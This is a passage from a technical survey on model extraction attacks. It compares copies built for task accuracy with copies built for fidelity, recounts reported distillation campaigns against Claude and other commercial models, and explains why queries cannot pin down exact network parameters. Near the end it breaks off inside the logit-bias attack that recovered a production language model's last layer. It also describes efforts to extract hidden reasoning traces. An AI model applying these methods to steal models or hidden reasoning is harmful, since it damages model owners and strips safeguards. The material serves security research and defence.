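A model trained on the victim's answers can end up more accurate than the victim. Suppose the victim mislabels one cat picture in ten at random. The copy is trained on similar pictures, nine in ten of them labelled "cat", and since nothing in the pictures predicts the exceptions, its best guess is "cat" every time. The copy therefore tends not to reproduce random errors, but it will learn a consistent one, such as calling every black cat a dog. The attacker can also add correct labels of its own, use more data or choose a better architecture. However, no copy in the ImageNet and MixMatch experiments was more accurate than its victim.

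High task accuracy doesn't indicate which of the victim's errors the copy repeats. Even if the attacker wants those errors, training can reproduce them only with limited precision. High accuracy also doesn't imply that the two models have the same internals, since the copy may have a different architecture and will have different parameters.

Task accuracy also doesn't measure how the copy behaves on inputs outside the task. Shafran and colleagues built victim models that answered normally when they were confident and otherwise returned invented but consistent predictions. Attackers who relied on unrelated images did much worse against these victims, in most cases no better than if they had never sent those images. An attacker with images from the victim's task would hardly be affected, and its copy would be just as accurate on the task while behaving quite unlike the victim elsewhere.

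### Language models: scores in place of labels

A large language model doesn't choose from a fixed list of classes. Its input is a prompt and its answer is a text, and for most prompts many different texts would be right. The method carries over all the same: the attacker collects prompts, records the responses, and trains its own model to produce them. The measure of success has to change, because there is no single true label $y$. Developers instead use a score $s$, which might be 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The goal is then to maximise

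$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_A}\big[s(x, \hat{O}(x))\big],$$

the copy's average score on the task. If $s$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for any other, this is the formula for task accuracy again.

The cost of labels also changes. Paying someone to name the object in a photograph costs 4 cents, but an expert may need hours to write a worked solution to a hard programming problem. The argument that an attacker could buy its labels elsewhere is much weaker when labels are the main expense.

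Laboratories that sell access to these models report large-scale copying. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports a campaign that sent over 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. Anthropic reports far larger figures. It accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026 and named seven in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude.

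| Laboratory | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
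| SenseTime | – | no count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

An exchange does not necessarily become a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot also passed customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its own, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Several details in the reports suggest that the goal was task accuracy. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Someone who wanted a faithful copy of the old model would have had no reason to switch. According to the September report, Zhipu collected answers to security problems from another American company's model and had Claude grade them, so its training data combined one victim's answers with another's grades. Zhipu also had Claude score and filter its training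 data, which removes mistakes that a faithful copy would have to reproduce. In a February letter to a committee of the US Congress, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also lists large-scale data cleaning among the stages of Chinese companies' distillation.

DeepSeek wanted some answers that would make its model behave differently from Claude. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked for "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. Anthropic also warns that copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. One would expect this from task-accuracy extraction, since learning to refuse such requests does not raise a model's score on a coding test.

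### How much capability transfers

The number of exchanges indicates how much effort someone made, but not what they gained. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation significantly improves a model's coding, reasoning and use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contain little on those subjects. It gives no figures for either claim.

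OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a controlled study of cyber skills in which every training run started from the same pretrained student model. Some runs used only the final answers, reasoning summaries, and tool use that a customer normally sees. Others added the exact reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that the model writes before it answers. Because the starting point was the same, a difference in final skill can be attributed to the traces.

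Reasoning traces, like a classifier's probabilities, contain information that the final answer leaves out, and a service can withhold them. OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold traces, and attackers have tried to recover them anyway. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against the better-defended GPT-6.2 Astra.

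Outsiders cannot run such a comparison on the accused companies' products, because it would require a second version of Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi, trained in the same way but without Claude's responses. Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but its evidence is about access and intent.

DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations by late February, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment in June, when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. On September 9, China's Ministry of Commerce similarly called distillation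 a neutral technique and said the American claims lacked factual and legal grounds, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, but objects to the use of fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms of service.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most contested case. Moonshot denied in July that it had made the model by distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt that July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’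 encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. The campaign peaked at 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users in two days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate.

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes more direct evidence, a study that found Kimi K3 unusually likely to continue passages of Claude's reasoning. This suggests that Kimi K3 learned from such text, but a model can pick up another model's phrasing without getting much of its own skill from that model.

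## Fidelity extraction: agreeing with the victim, errors included

An attacker who wants fidelity usually trains a substitute model the same way as one who wants task accuracy, but judges it by the percentage of inputs on which it agrees with the victim. That percentage means little unless the attacker specifies the inputs and what counts as agreement.

### Which inputs

A copy that serves one purpose well may be poor for another. In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) stole a CIFAR-10 classifier with three existing attacks. ActiveThief sends the victim real photographs, while MAZE and DFME generate synthetic images. They ran each attack with both ordinary training and their own improved procedure, then used the copies against the victim. All figures are percentages.

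| Copy | Label agreement on test images | Adversarial examples that also fool the victim | Accuracy of membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE, ordinary | 68.82 | 69.72 | 61.87 |
| ActiveThief, ordinary | 83.54 | 39.35 | 68.00 |
| ActiveThief, improved | 87.86 | 47.20 | 78.70 |
| DFME, ordinary | 91.35 | 85.40 | 71.75 |
| DFME, improved | 98.99 | 99.72 | 81.73 |

The improved ActiveThief copy agrees with the victim on far more test images than the ordinary MAZE copy does, but is much worse for building adversarial examples. Adversarial examples differ slightly from natural images, and the MAZE copy probably learned more about the victim's behaviour on such images from its synthetic queries. An attacker who wants to build adversarial examples should therefore measure agreement on images altered in the same way.

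The improved ActiveThief copy worked better for membership inference than the ordinary DFME copy, even though it agreed with the victim less often. Membership inference depends partly on unusual records, which models tend to memorise. These records are rare, so a copy's average agreement with the victim over a test set can be high even if it matches the victim poorly on them.

A researcher who copies a lender's model to check whether it discriminates needs a separate fidelity score for each group of applicants. If a minority makes up 10% of applicants, a copy with 95% fidelity overall could contradict the lender's model on half of that minority. When Baltz and colleagues made variants of their stolen census-income model, the variants had similar overall fidelity, but the gap between their predictions for Black and White people varied noticeably.

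*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit models' explanations, recommends also testing on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space if the attacker claims to have recovered the victim's function. A decision tree may have branches that no test record reaches, and only unusual inputs would reveal that the copy lacks them. Uniform sampling works well for tables with a few columns. For images, nearly every uniform sample is static, so the score measures agreement on inputs that matter little to most attackers.

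### What counts as agreement

If the victim returns 67% cat, 24% dog and 9% horse, label agreement cannot separate a copy that returns 60%, 28% and 12% from one that returns 40%, 35% and 25%. A common measure that can is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the victim's probabilities $p$ and the copy's probabilities $q$ are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

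It is about 0.01 for the first copy and 0.16 for the second. An attacker can turn it into a similarity function $S$ by setting a threshold. At 0.05, the first copy passes and the second fails. That is a better test for membership inference. Baltz and colleagues found such differences among variants of a stolen eye-scan classifier. Label agreement stayed at about 92%, but the probabilities for the same scan varied substantially.

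Text needs a different measure, because two good answers rarely match word for word. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) measures fidelity with BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. With 1,000 queries per attack, the attack with the highest BERTScore did not produce the most accurate copy. Another attack, Model Leeching, came close to the best accuracy but had the lowest fidelity. It trains its copy only on the answer extracted from each response, so the copy learns to solve the tasks but not to write like the victim.

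### The Fashion-MNIST experiment

Jagielski and colleagues tested how much fidelity ordinary training can achieve under ideal conditions. The victim classified Fashion-MNIST images, small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, with about 90% accuracy. The attacker had the victim's exact training images and knew every detail of how the victim was trained. The attacker labelled the images by querying the victim, then trained copies on those labels.

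Even then, training involves chance. The starting weights and the order in which the network sees the images are random. The graphics processor adds more randomness because it may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. The researchers matched the starting weights and image order to the victim's, separately and together, and ran each setting ten times. They tested the copies on ordinary test images, on adversarial images made to fool the victim by shifting pixels about a tenth of their range, and on uniform noise.

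| Randomness shared with the victim | Test images | Adversarial images | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and image order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Image order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Fixing the randomness made almost no difference on test images. On adversarial images and noise, it helped only when the attacker had both the starting weights and the image order. Training had constrained the victim's behaviour mostly on pictures of clothing, so its behaviour on these other inputs depended more on the randomness of each run.

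Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the exact training set cannot exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%. Foerster and colleagues cite this figure as the maximum that the copy reached. It is too low as a general ceiling, because Jagielski and colleagues report 95% on the same data set elsewhere in their paper. Training the copy to match the victim's gradients (how its output changes with each pixel) as well as its answers raised this to 96.5%, though that method needs more than query access. On house numbers, an easier task, their MixMatch copy reached 97.61%.

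It is also unclear whether the percentages measure fidelity to the victim, as the table's caption says, or agreement among the ten copies, as the text says. If the text is right and any two copies agree on 93.4% of the test images, at least one of them contradicts the victim on each of the other 6.6%. Their average fidelity is then at most 96.7%, a weaker limit. If the caption is right, the models differ by more than chance, because the victim presumably learned from the true labels and the copies learned from the victim's answers.

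Either way, the experiment shows that this training procedure leaves the labels of some test images, mostly atypical ones, to chance. The researchers ranked the test images in several ways by how typical each was of its class. In the two rankings that best predicted agreement, nearly all of their 90 models gave the same label to each image in roughly the most typical half. The copies are therefore least reliable on the outliers that matter for membership inference.

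### A lower bound for random networks

Jagielski and colleagues also cite a theoretical reason to doubt that training can deliver high fidelity. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) considers learners that use only noisy averages of the data, which they obtain through statistical queries. In each query, the learner picks a function $\psi$ of an input $x$ and its label $O(x)$, and receives the average of $\psi(x, O(x))$ over all inputs, accurate to within some tolerance $\tau$. For example, the learner might ask how often the victim answers "yes" when a certain pixel is bright.

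Gradient descent fits this description because each step uses an average over many examples. A smaller tolerance requires more data. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) puts the number of random examples needed to answer one query with tolerance $\tau$ at roughly $1/\tau^2$, or 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01.

Das and colleagues studied networks with random weights in which each unit outputs only +1 or −1, depending on the sign of its input. They showed that such a network pushes similar inputs apart. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between two inputs, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. After one layer, its expected value is

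$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(c).$$

Two inputs that share 95% of their entries start with a cosine of 0.9. If the cosine follows its expected value, it falls to 0.71, 0.51, 0.34 and 0.22 over the next four layers. After many layers, the network treats the two inputs almost as if they were unrelated, so knowing its answer on one input is almost no help in predicting its answer on a similar one.

As a result, any function that the learner can choose in advance has almost no correlation with the network's output. The averages it asks for are nearly the same for most random networks, and the noise hides the small differences that remain. Suppose the learner makes $p$ queries with a tolerance of $1/r$ and wants to beat a coin flip by $1/q$ on a network of depth $h$. The theorem requires

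$$p \cdot \max(r, q)^2 > e^{ch}$$

for some constant $c > 0$ (no longer the cosine). The learner needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance, and a small tolerance in turn needs exponentially many examples. Since the labels come from the network itself, this is a limit on fidelity.

Das and colleagues gave each student network 10 million labelled examples and the right architecture. The students did almost perfectly on shallow random networks but no better than guessing on the deepest, which had up to 20 layers. Making the students twice as wide did not help.

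The proof does not cover the ReLU networks that most extraction papers attack. Das and colleagues left that case as a conjecture, supported by partial calculations and the experiments. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the bound to every activation function that meets a certain condition, but still only for random weights.

The bound may well not apply to trained networks. A useful classifier gives the same label to two similar pictures of a cat, whereas a deep random network pushes their representations apart. The victim also learned its behaviour by gradient descent, so a similar learner can evidently find something close to it, at least on the kind of inputs the victim was trained for. That argument does not extend to the victim's exact mistakes or to its answers on noise, which its training never specified. The bound also doesn't apply to attacks that solve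 for the weights by comparing individual answers at carefully chosen inputs.

### Students that could match their teachers but don't

Distillation research gives more direct evidence about trained networks. Researchers train a "student" model to copy a "teacher", usually under better conditions than an attacker has. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied how closely a student matches a teacher with the same architecture. A perfect match is possible in that case, because the student could have the same weights as the teacher.

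On a small problem, they trained a digit classifier, the teacher, on only 200 images, so that it was wrong about 15% of the time. They then distilled it into a student using the 60,000 standard training digits and up to 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits, so it must have repeated more than nine in ten of the teacher's mistakes. This rules out any general ceiling on agreement near 93%.

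On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement between student and teacher stayed below 80% even when synthetic images were added to the student's training data. With few training images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. With more, it agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate, as one would expect if it was learning the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was a more accurate group of five networks, the best agreement was about 86%. Much of that agreement may not have come from training on this teacher, since students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as well.

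One possible explanation is that the student sees too few inputs, or the wrong ones. To test this, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half, trained the teacher on one half, and distilled students on each. The student that used the unseen half had higher fidelity but lower accuracy than the one that used the teacher's training images. Lacking the victim's training data may therefore hurt an attacker's fidelity less than its accuracy. But the gain in fidelity was small, and the best agreement was only about 85%.

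The main obstacle was the training. In a simplified test with a smaller network, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to agreement on test images, which fits the Fashion-MNIST result. When the researchers started it 25% of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights, it still failed to match the teacher, but at 37.5% it reached nearly 100% agreement. From further away, gradient descent settled on a different and worse solution.

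Imperfect agreement can still be useful. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students never fully matched their teachers, but across several data sets and sizes, the students whose agreement rose most tended to gain the most accuracy from distillation. The paper suggests that agreement may drive the gain when data is scarce, as it often is for an attacker.

### Going beyond ordinary training

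If starting near the victim's weights solves the problem, an attacker might try to estimate them first. Xiao and colleagues do this with a fact about averages. If the inputs $x$ are random numbers from a standard normal distribution, then for a victim $O$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[O(x)\,x^{\top}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla O(x)\big].$$

The attacker can estimate the left side from queries alone. The right side is the victim's average gradient, which is a combination of the first layer's weights because every input passes through that layer. The attacker uses an algorithm to separate the combination into likely weights and starts the copy from them. Xiao and colleagues also give each layer of the copy five times as many units, so that some are more likely to start near each of the victim's. Finally, they train the copy again on all the answers they collected.

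With DFME's synthetic queries, this raised fidelity on CIFAR-10 from 91.35% to 98.99%. Both the victim and the improved copy were 90.13% accurate, so the copy must have repeated at least about 90% of the victim's mistakes. On Fashion-MNIST, the best copy reached 96.50% fidelity, again above the supposed ceiling.

Most of the CIFAR-10 gain came from the extra width, which alone raised fidelity to 97.92%. The estimated starting weights alone raised it to only 91.72%. These estimates were just 6% closer to the victim's first-layer weights than random weights were, so the attack did not really get the head start that worked for Stanton and colleagues.

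It also needed up to 50 million queries. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a price of $1.20 per thousand queries for the image service Clarifai. At that price, 50 million queries would cost $60,000. With real photographs and far fewer queries, the same improvements reached only 87.86%.

Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper method against commercial services. They first trained the copy's lower layers on unlabelled images, then queried the victim only on the images the copy was least certain about. Against Clarifai's filter for sexual and other unsuitable images, they reached 95.1% fidelity with 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. But such a filter sorts images into few classes, so two unrelated filters might also agree quite often.

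### Defences that alter or withhold scores

*ADS-C* (2026) proposes a defence that aims to spoil copies by changing the service's scores but not the top label, so honest customers still get the right class. On CIFAR-10, it cut the copy's agreement with the victim from 83% to 52%, and the copy's accuracy fell correspondingly. The defence therefore hinders both theft and reconnaissance, at least until the attacker ignores the scores and trains on the unchanged labels.

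Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that altered scores can reduce fidelity more than accuracy when the copy is already very close to the victim. A defence called Adaptive Misinformation lowered the fidelity of their best CIFAR-10 copy from 98.99% to 94.00%, but its accuracy only from 90.13% to 88.41%. The gap between the two, which reflects how many more of the victim's mistakes the copy repeats than corrects, fell from 8.9 to 5.6 points. The defence therefore removed some of the errors that a reconnaissance attacker wants, but left a thief with a model nearly as accurate as before. For the weaker ActiveThief copy, a different defence called GRAD² reduced fidelity and accuracy about equally.

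Returning only the top five scores did not protect accuracy in Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet attack, and it barely lowered fidelity. They report top-five fidelity, which presumably measures how often the victim's label is among the copy's five most likely labels. With all of ImageNet's training images, their larger copy scored 96.24% when the victim returned every probability and 95.85% when it returned only the top five. A model trained on ImageNet's public labels, without querying the victim, scored 95.11%.

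## Why inputs and outputs cannot reveal the exact parameters

An attacker cannot work out a neural network's exact parameters by querying it, because many different parameter settings give the same answer to every query. This is true even if the service returns exact logits, adds no noise, and accepts any number of queries.

### Changes that leave every output the same

A network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units computes a sum with one term per unit:

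$$O(x) = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{h} v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Unit $i$ has incoming weights $w_i$, a bias $b_i$, and outgoing weights $v_i$, one for each logit. The output biases are $\beta$.

Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the network's output, as long as each unit keeps its own weights and bias, because the order of terms doesn't affect a sum. The toy digit classifier with 16 hidden units has 16!, or about 21 trillion, such orders.

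One can also rescale a unit. For any $c > 0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ changes nothing. With a single input and $c = 2$, for example,

$$2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1) = 1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(6x-2).$$

Both sides are zero up to $x = 1/3$ and then rise with a slope of 6. An attacker can use queries to locate the bend, at $-b/w$, and measure the slope, $vw$. These two numbers don't determine the unit's three parameters, so infinitely many parameter settings fit.

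The factor must be positive. With $c = -1$, the left side becomes $-2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(1-3x)$, which is zero to the right of $1/3$ instead of to the left. An attacker must therefore find the sign of each unit's weights but can ignore the size of the factor, as *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) explains.

In a deeper network, every hidden unit has a factor of its own. *Geometry-induced Regularization* gives the general rule. If unit $i$ has the factor $c_i$, and inputs and outputs have the factor 1, the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ and the bias of unit $j$ change as follows:

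$$w_{i\to j} \mapsto \frac{c_j}{c_i}\,w_{i\to j}, \qquad b_j \mapsto c_j\,b_j.$$

Other changes alter the architecture without affecting the outputs. One can add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, or one that never switches on. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a first-layer unit with only negative weights and a negative bias never switches on. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found units in their trained networks that were always or almost always off. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses another change, which duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. An attacker with only query access therefore cannot determine even how wide the victim's layers are.

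All parameter settings that compute the same function form an equivalence class. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an attacker who has only inputs and outputs can at best identify this class.

The toy classifier has 12,730 parameters, and each of its 16 hidden units has one free factor, so its logits can determine at most 12,714 independent numbers. If the service returns probabilities instead, the limit falls by another 17, because adding the same amount to all ten of a hidden unit's outgoing weights, or to all ten output biases, shifts every logit equally and doesn't change the probabilities.

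### Why more queries do not help

Suppose two different parameter settings, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, compute the same function, and an attacker runs the same attack against each. The first query is the same in both runs because the attacker has seen nothing yet. The answers are also the same, so the second query is the same, and so is every later one. Both runs therefore produce the same record and end with the same guess, which can match only one of the two settings.

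An attack that makes random choices does no better. The argument applies to each possible outcome of those choices, so

$$\Pr[\text{guess } \theta \mid \text{victim } \theta] + \Pr[\text{guess } \theta' \mid \text{victim } \theta'] \le 1.$$

Even with unlimited computing power and the victim's output for every possible input, an attacker could not distinguish between parameter settings that produce the same outputs. If $N$ such settings are equally likely, the attacker's chance of picking the right one is at most $1/N$.

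All orders of a layer's units are normally equally likely, because owners draw each unit's starting weights at random from the same distribution and gradient descent applies the same rule to every unit. Swapping two units' starting weights would swap the trained units and change nothing else. An attacker who has worked out everything except the order of $h$ distinct units therefore guesses the order correctly with probability $1/h!$. For 16 units, this is about 5 in $10^{14}$. Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested part of their method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units, which can be ordered in more than $10^{4000}$ ways.

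These odds assume that the attacker knows nothing about the random choices made in training. An attacker with the starting weights might match each recovered unit to the starting unit it most resembled. Repeating the training would be less reliable, because copies in the Fashion-MNIST experiment differed even when they shared starting weights and image order.

The argument also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Very precise outputs might therefore reveal something about the order, though this information would come from the rounding, not the function itself.

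### Models with no such ambiguity

The impossibility argument applies only when two different parameter settings compute the same function. In linear regression, $f(x) = w \cdot x + \beta$, different parameters always give different functions. As with the logistic regression that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, an attacker can solve for every parameter with $d+1$ suitable queries, to the precision of the answers. Exact extraction is therefore possible even from a plaintext service, which computes on unencrypted inputs and returns only the final answer.

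*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) describes a protocol in which several organisations jointly train the last, linear layer of a classifier and keep it encrypted throughout. A customer runs the public part of the model to turn an input into $d$ features, then sends those features for classification. If the protocol returned scores, a customer could choose the features and solve for the layer from $d+1$ answers, despite the encryption. The protocol therefore returns only the label.

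Some linear models do have a symmetry. A linear classifier with ten classes has a row of weights for each class, and adding the same list of numbers to every row leaves its probabilities unchanged. But an attacker who knows how the owner trained the model may still be able to recover the exact parameters. At every step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy, the changes to the ten rows add up to zero. If all the weights started at zero, the rows still add up to zero at the end. Only one of the equivalent sets of weights has that property, so an attacker who knows the weights started at zero can identify it.

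### Clues to the scale of a ReLU unit

Training can leave clues in ReLU networks too. Many owners use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Let $m$ be the length of a unit's incoming weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and $n$ the length of its outgoing weights. Rescaling by $c$ changes the unit's share of the penalty to

$$c^2 m^2 + \frac{n^2}{c^2},$$

which is smallest when $c^2 = n/m$. Both lengths then equal $\sqrt{mn}$. The function $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)$ has incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 2, so if the penalty leaves out biases, its balanced form is about

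$$2.45\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2.45x - 0.82).$$

An attacker who knows that the owner used weight decay should therefore guess that incoming and outgoing weights are about equal in length. Without weight decay, gradient descent in very small steps preserves the difference between the squared length of the incoming weights and bias and the squared length of the outgoing weights, so knowing how the owner chose the starting weights also helps.

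Such clues give only an estimate of the scale, since training usually stops before the balance is perfect and real training steps are not infinitely small. They don't help with the order, because the penalty is the same for every order.

### Other activation functions

Reordering works with any activation function, as *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) notes, but rescaling works only with ReLU and similar functions. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) includes Leaky ReLU among these functions. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero.

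The older activation function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve. Doubling its input doesn't double its output, so rescaling fails. But $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, which allows a change of sign:

$$v\tanh(wx+b) = (-v)\tanh(-wx-b).$$

A layer of 16 tanh units therefore has $2^{16} \times 16!$ equivalent settings, about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$. This number is finite, so an attacker who knows the equivalence class could in principle list every candidate. In 1994 Fefferman proved that, under certain conditions, the function of a tanh network determines its architecture and weights up to sign flips and reorderings of units.

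Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, attack networks in which training also sets the slope for negative inputs. PReLU, the activation function in these networks, has a less obvious sign symmetry. Write $\sigma_s$ for the function with slope $s$. Then

$$\sigma_{0.25}(z) = -0.25\,\sigma_4(-z),$$

so a unit with slope 0.25 can be exchanged for one with slope 4, the opposite incoming weights and bias, and adjusted outgoing weights. Chen and colleagues assume that every slope is between 0 and 1, as nearly all trained slopes are, and this rules out the second version.

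### Symmetries that depend on the particular weights

Some ReLU networks have further symmetries, which arise from their particular weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways this can happen. One involves two units in consecutive layers that are never active together, as in

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 1\big), \qquad w \le 0.$$

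The inner unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is active only when $x$ is above 1, and the outer unit is active only when $x$ is below −1. The two are never active for the same input, so the weight $w$ between them never affects the output, and no query can reveal whether $w$ is −1 or −1,000.

In the second case, a unit stays off for every activation the earlier layers can produce, so small changes to its weights don't change the network's output. In the third, a later unit removes distinctions that earlier layers made. In the fourth, the earlier layers produce only a flat slice of the possible activations, which leaves part of the next layer's weights undetermined.

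Coincidences among the weights can also matter. Although flipping the sign of one ReLU unit changes the function, flipping several at once sometimes doesn't:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y).$$

This works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, and the three inputs add up to zero. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) reports that other researchers have completely characterised the symmetries of networks with one hidden layer, including some besides reordering and rescaling neurons.

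Deeper networks are harder to analyse. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2019) studies them through critical points, the inputs at which a unit switches on or off and the slope of the output changes. It proves that if the critical points of every two units in adjacent layers intersect, and some technical conditions hold, the function determines the parameters up to the order and scale of the units. It also shows that networks with symmetries beyond these are not vanishingly rare.

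Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output includes some ReLU networks with no extra symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues proved the same for architectures in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar have now proved it for every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units each. This implies that the toy classifier can reach the upper limit of 12,714 independent numbers.

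These theorems guarantee that each such architecture has a region of parameter settings without extra symmetries, but not that a particular trained network lies in that region. Removing superfluous units would not rule out extra symmetries either. Grillo and Montúfar constructed networks that have extra freedom in their weights even though no narrower version computes the same function.

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common extra symmetries are in networks with random weights. For each of 5,000 random parameter settings per architecture, they calculated how the output at many inputs responds to a small change in each parameter, then counted the independent responses. If the count reaches its theoretical maximum, rescaling is the only small parameter change that leaves the function unchanged. The table shows how often the count reached that maximum.

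| Width of input and hidden layers | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Extra freedom was therefore common in the deeper networks. The true percentages in the table may be somewhat higher, because a finite sample of inputs can miss a response. A network that reaches the maximum could still have a quite different parameter setting that computes the same function. The networks were also small and untrained. When the researchers kept the input at five numbers and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks at the maximum fell slightly, so greater width does not always increase that share.

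Extra symmetries make exact extraction even harder, but functionally equivalent extraction needs to find only one of the parameter sets that compute the same function. These symmetries also complicate the evaluation of an attack, because a researcher who matches the order and scale of the units and then compares weights could count a functionally equivalent copy as a failure.

### The last layer of a language model

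The best-known extraction of parameters from a commercial language model also stopped at a symmetry. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked models of OpenAI's with the company's permission. Such models are transformers, an architecture that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a logit for every possible next token. In the last step, the model multiplies a list $g$ of $h$ numbers, the hidden state, by a matrix $W$ with one row per token:

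$$z = Wg.$$

The vocabulary is much larger than $h$. In the open model LLaMA 7B, $h$ is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each answer is then a list of 32,000 logits, but every such list is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of $W$. Once the attacker has collected 4,096 independent answers, each new one is a combination of the earlier ones. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, counts the independent directions and so reveals $h$. It also yields a matrix

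$$\tilde{W} = WG,$$

where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. In other words, the attack recovers $W$ up to a linear change of basis.

No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and customers could add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The attack used a large bias $B$ to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to the token $R$ that was likeliest without any bias. If $y$ stands for a returned log-probability, then

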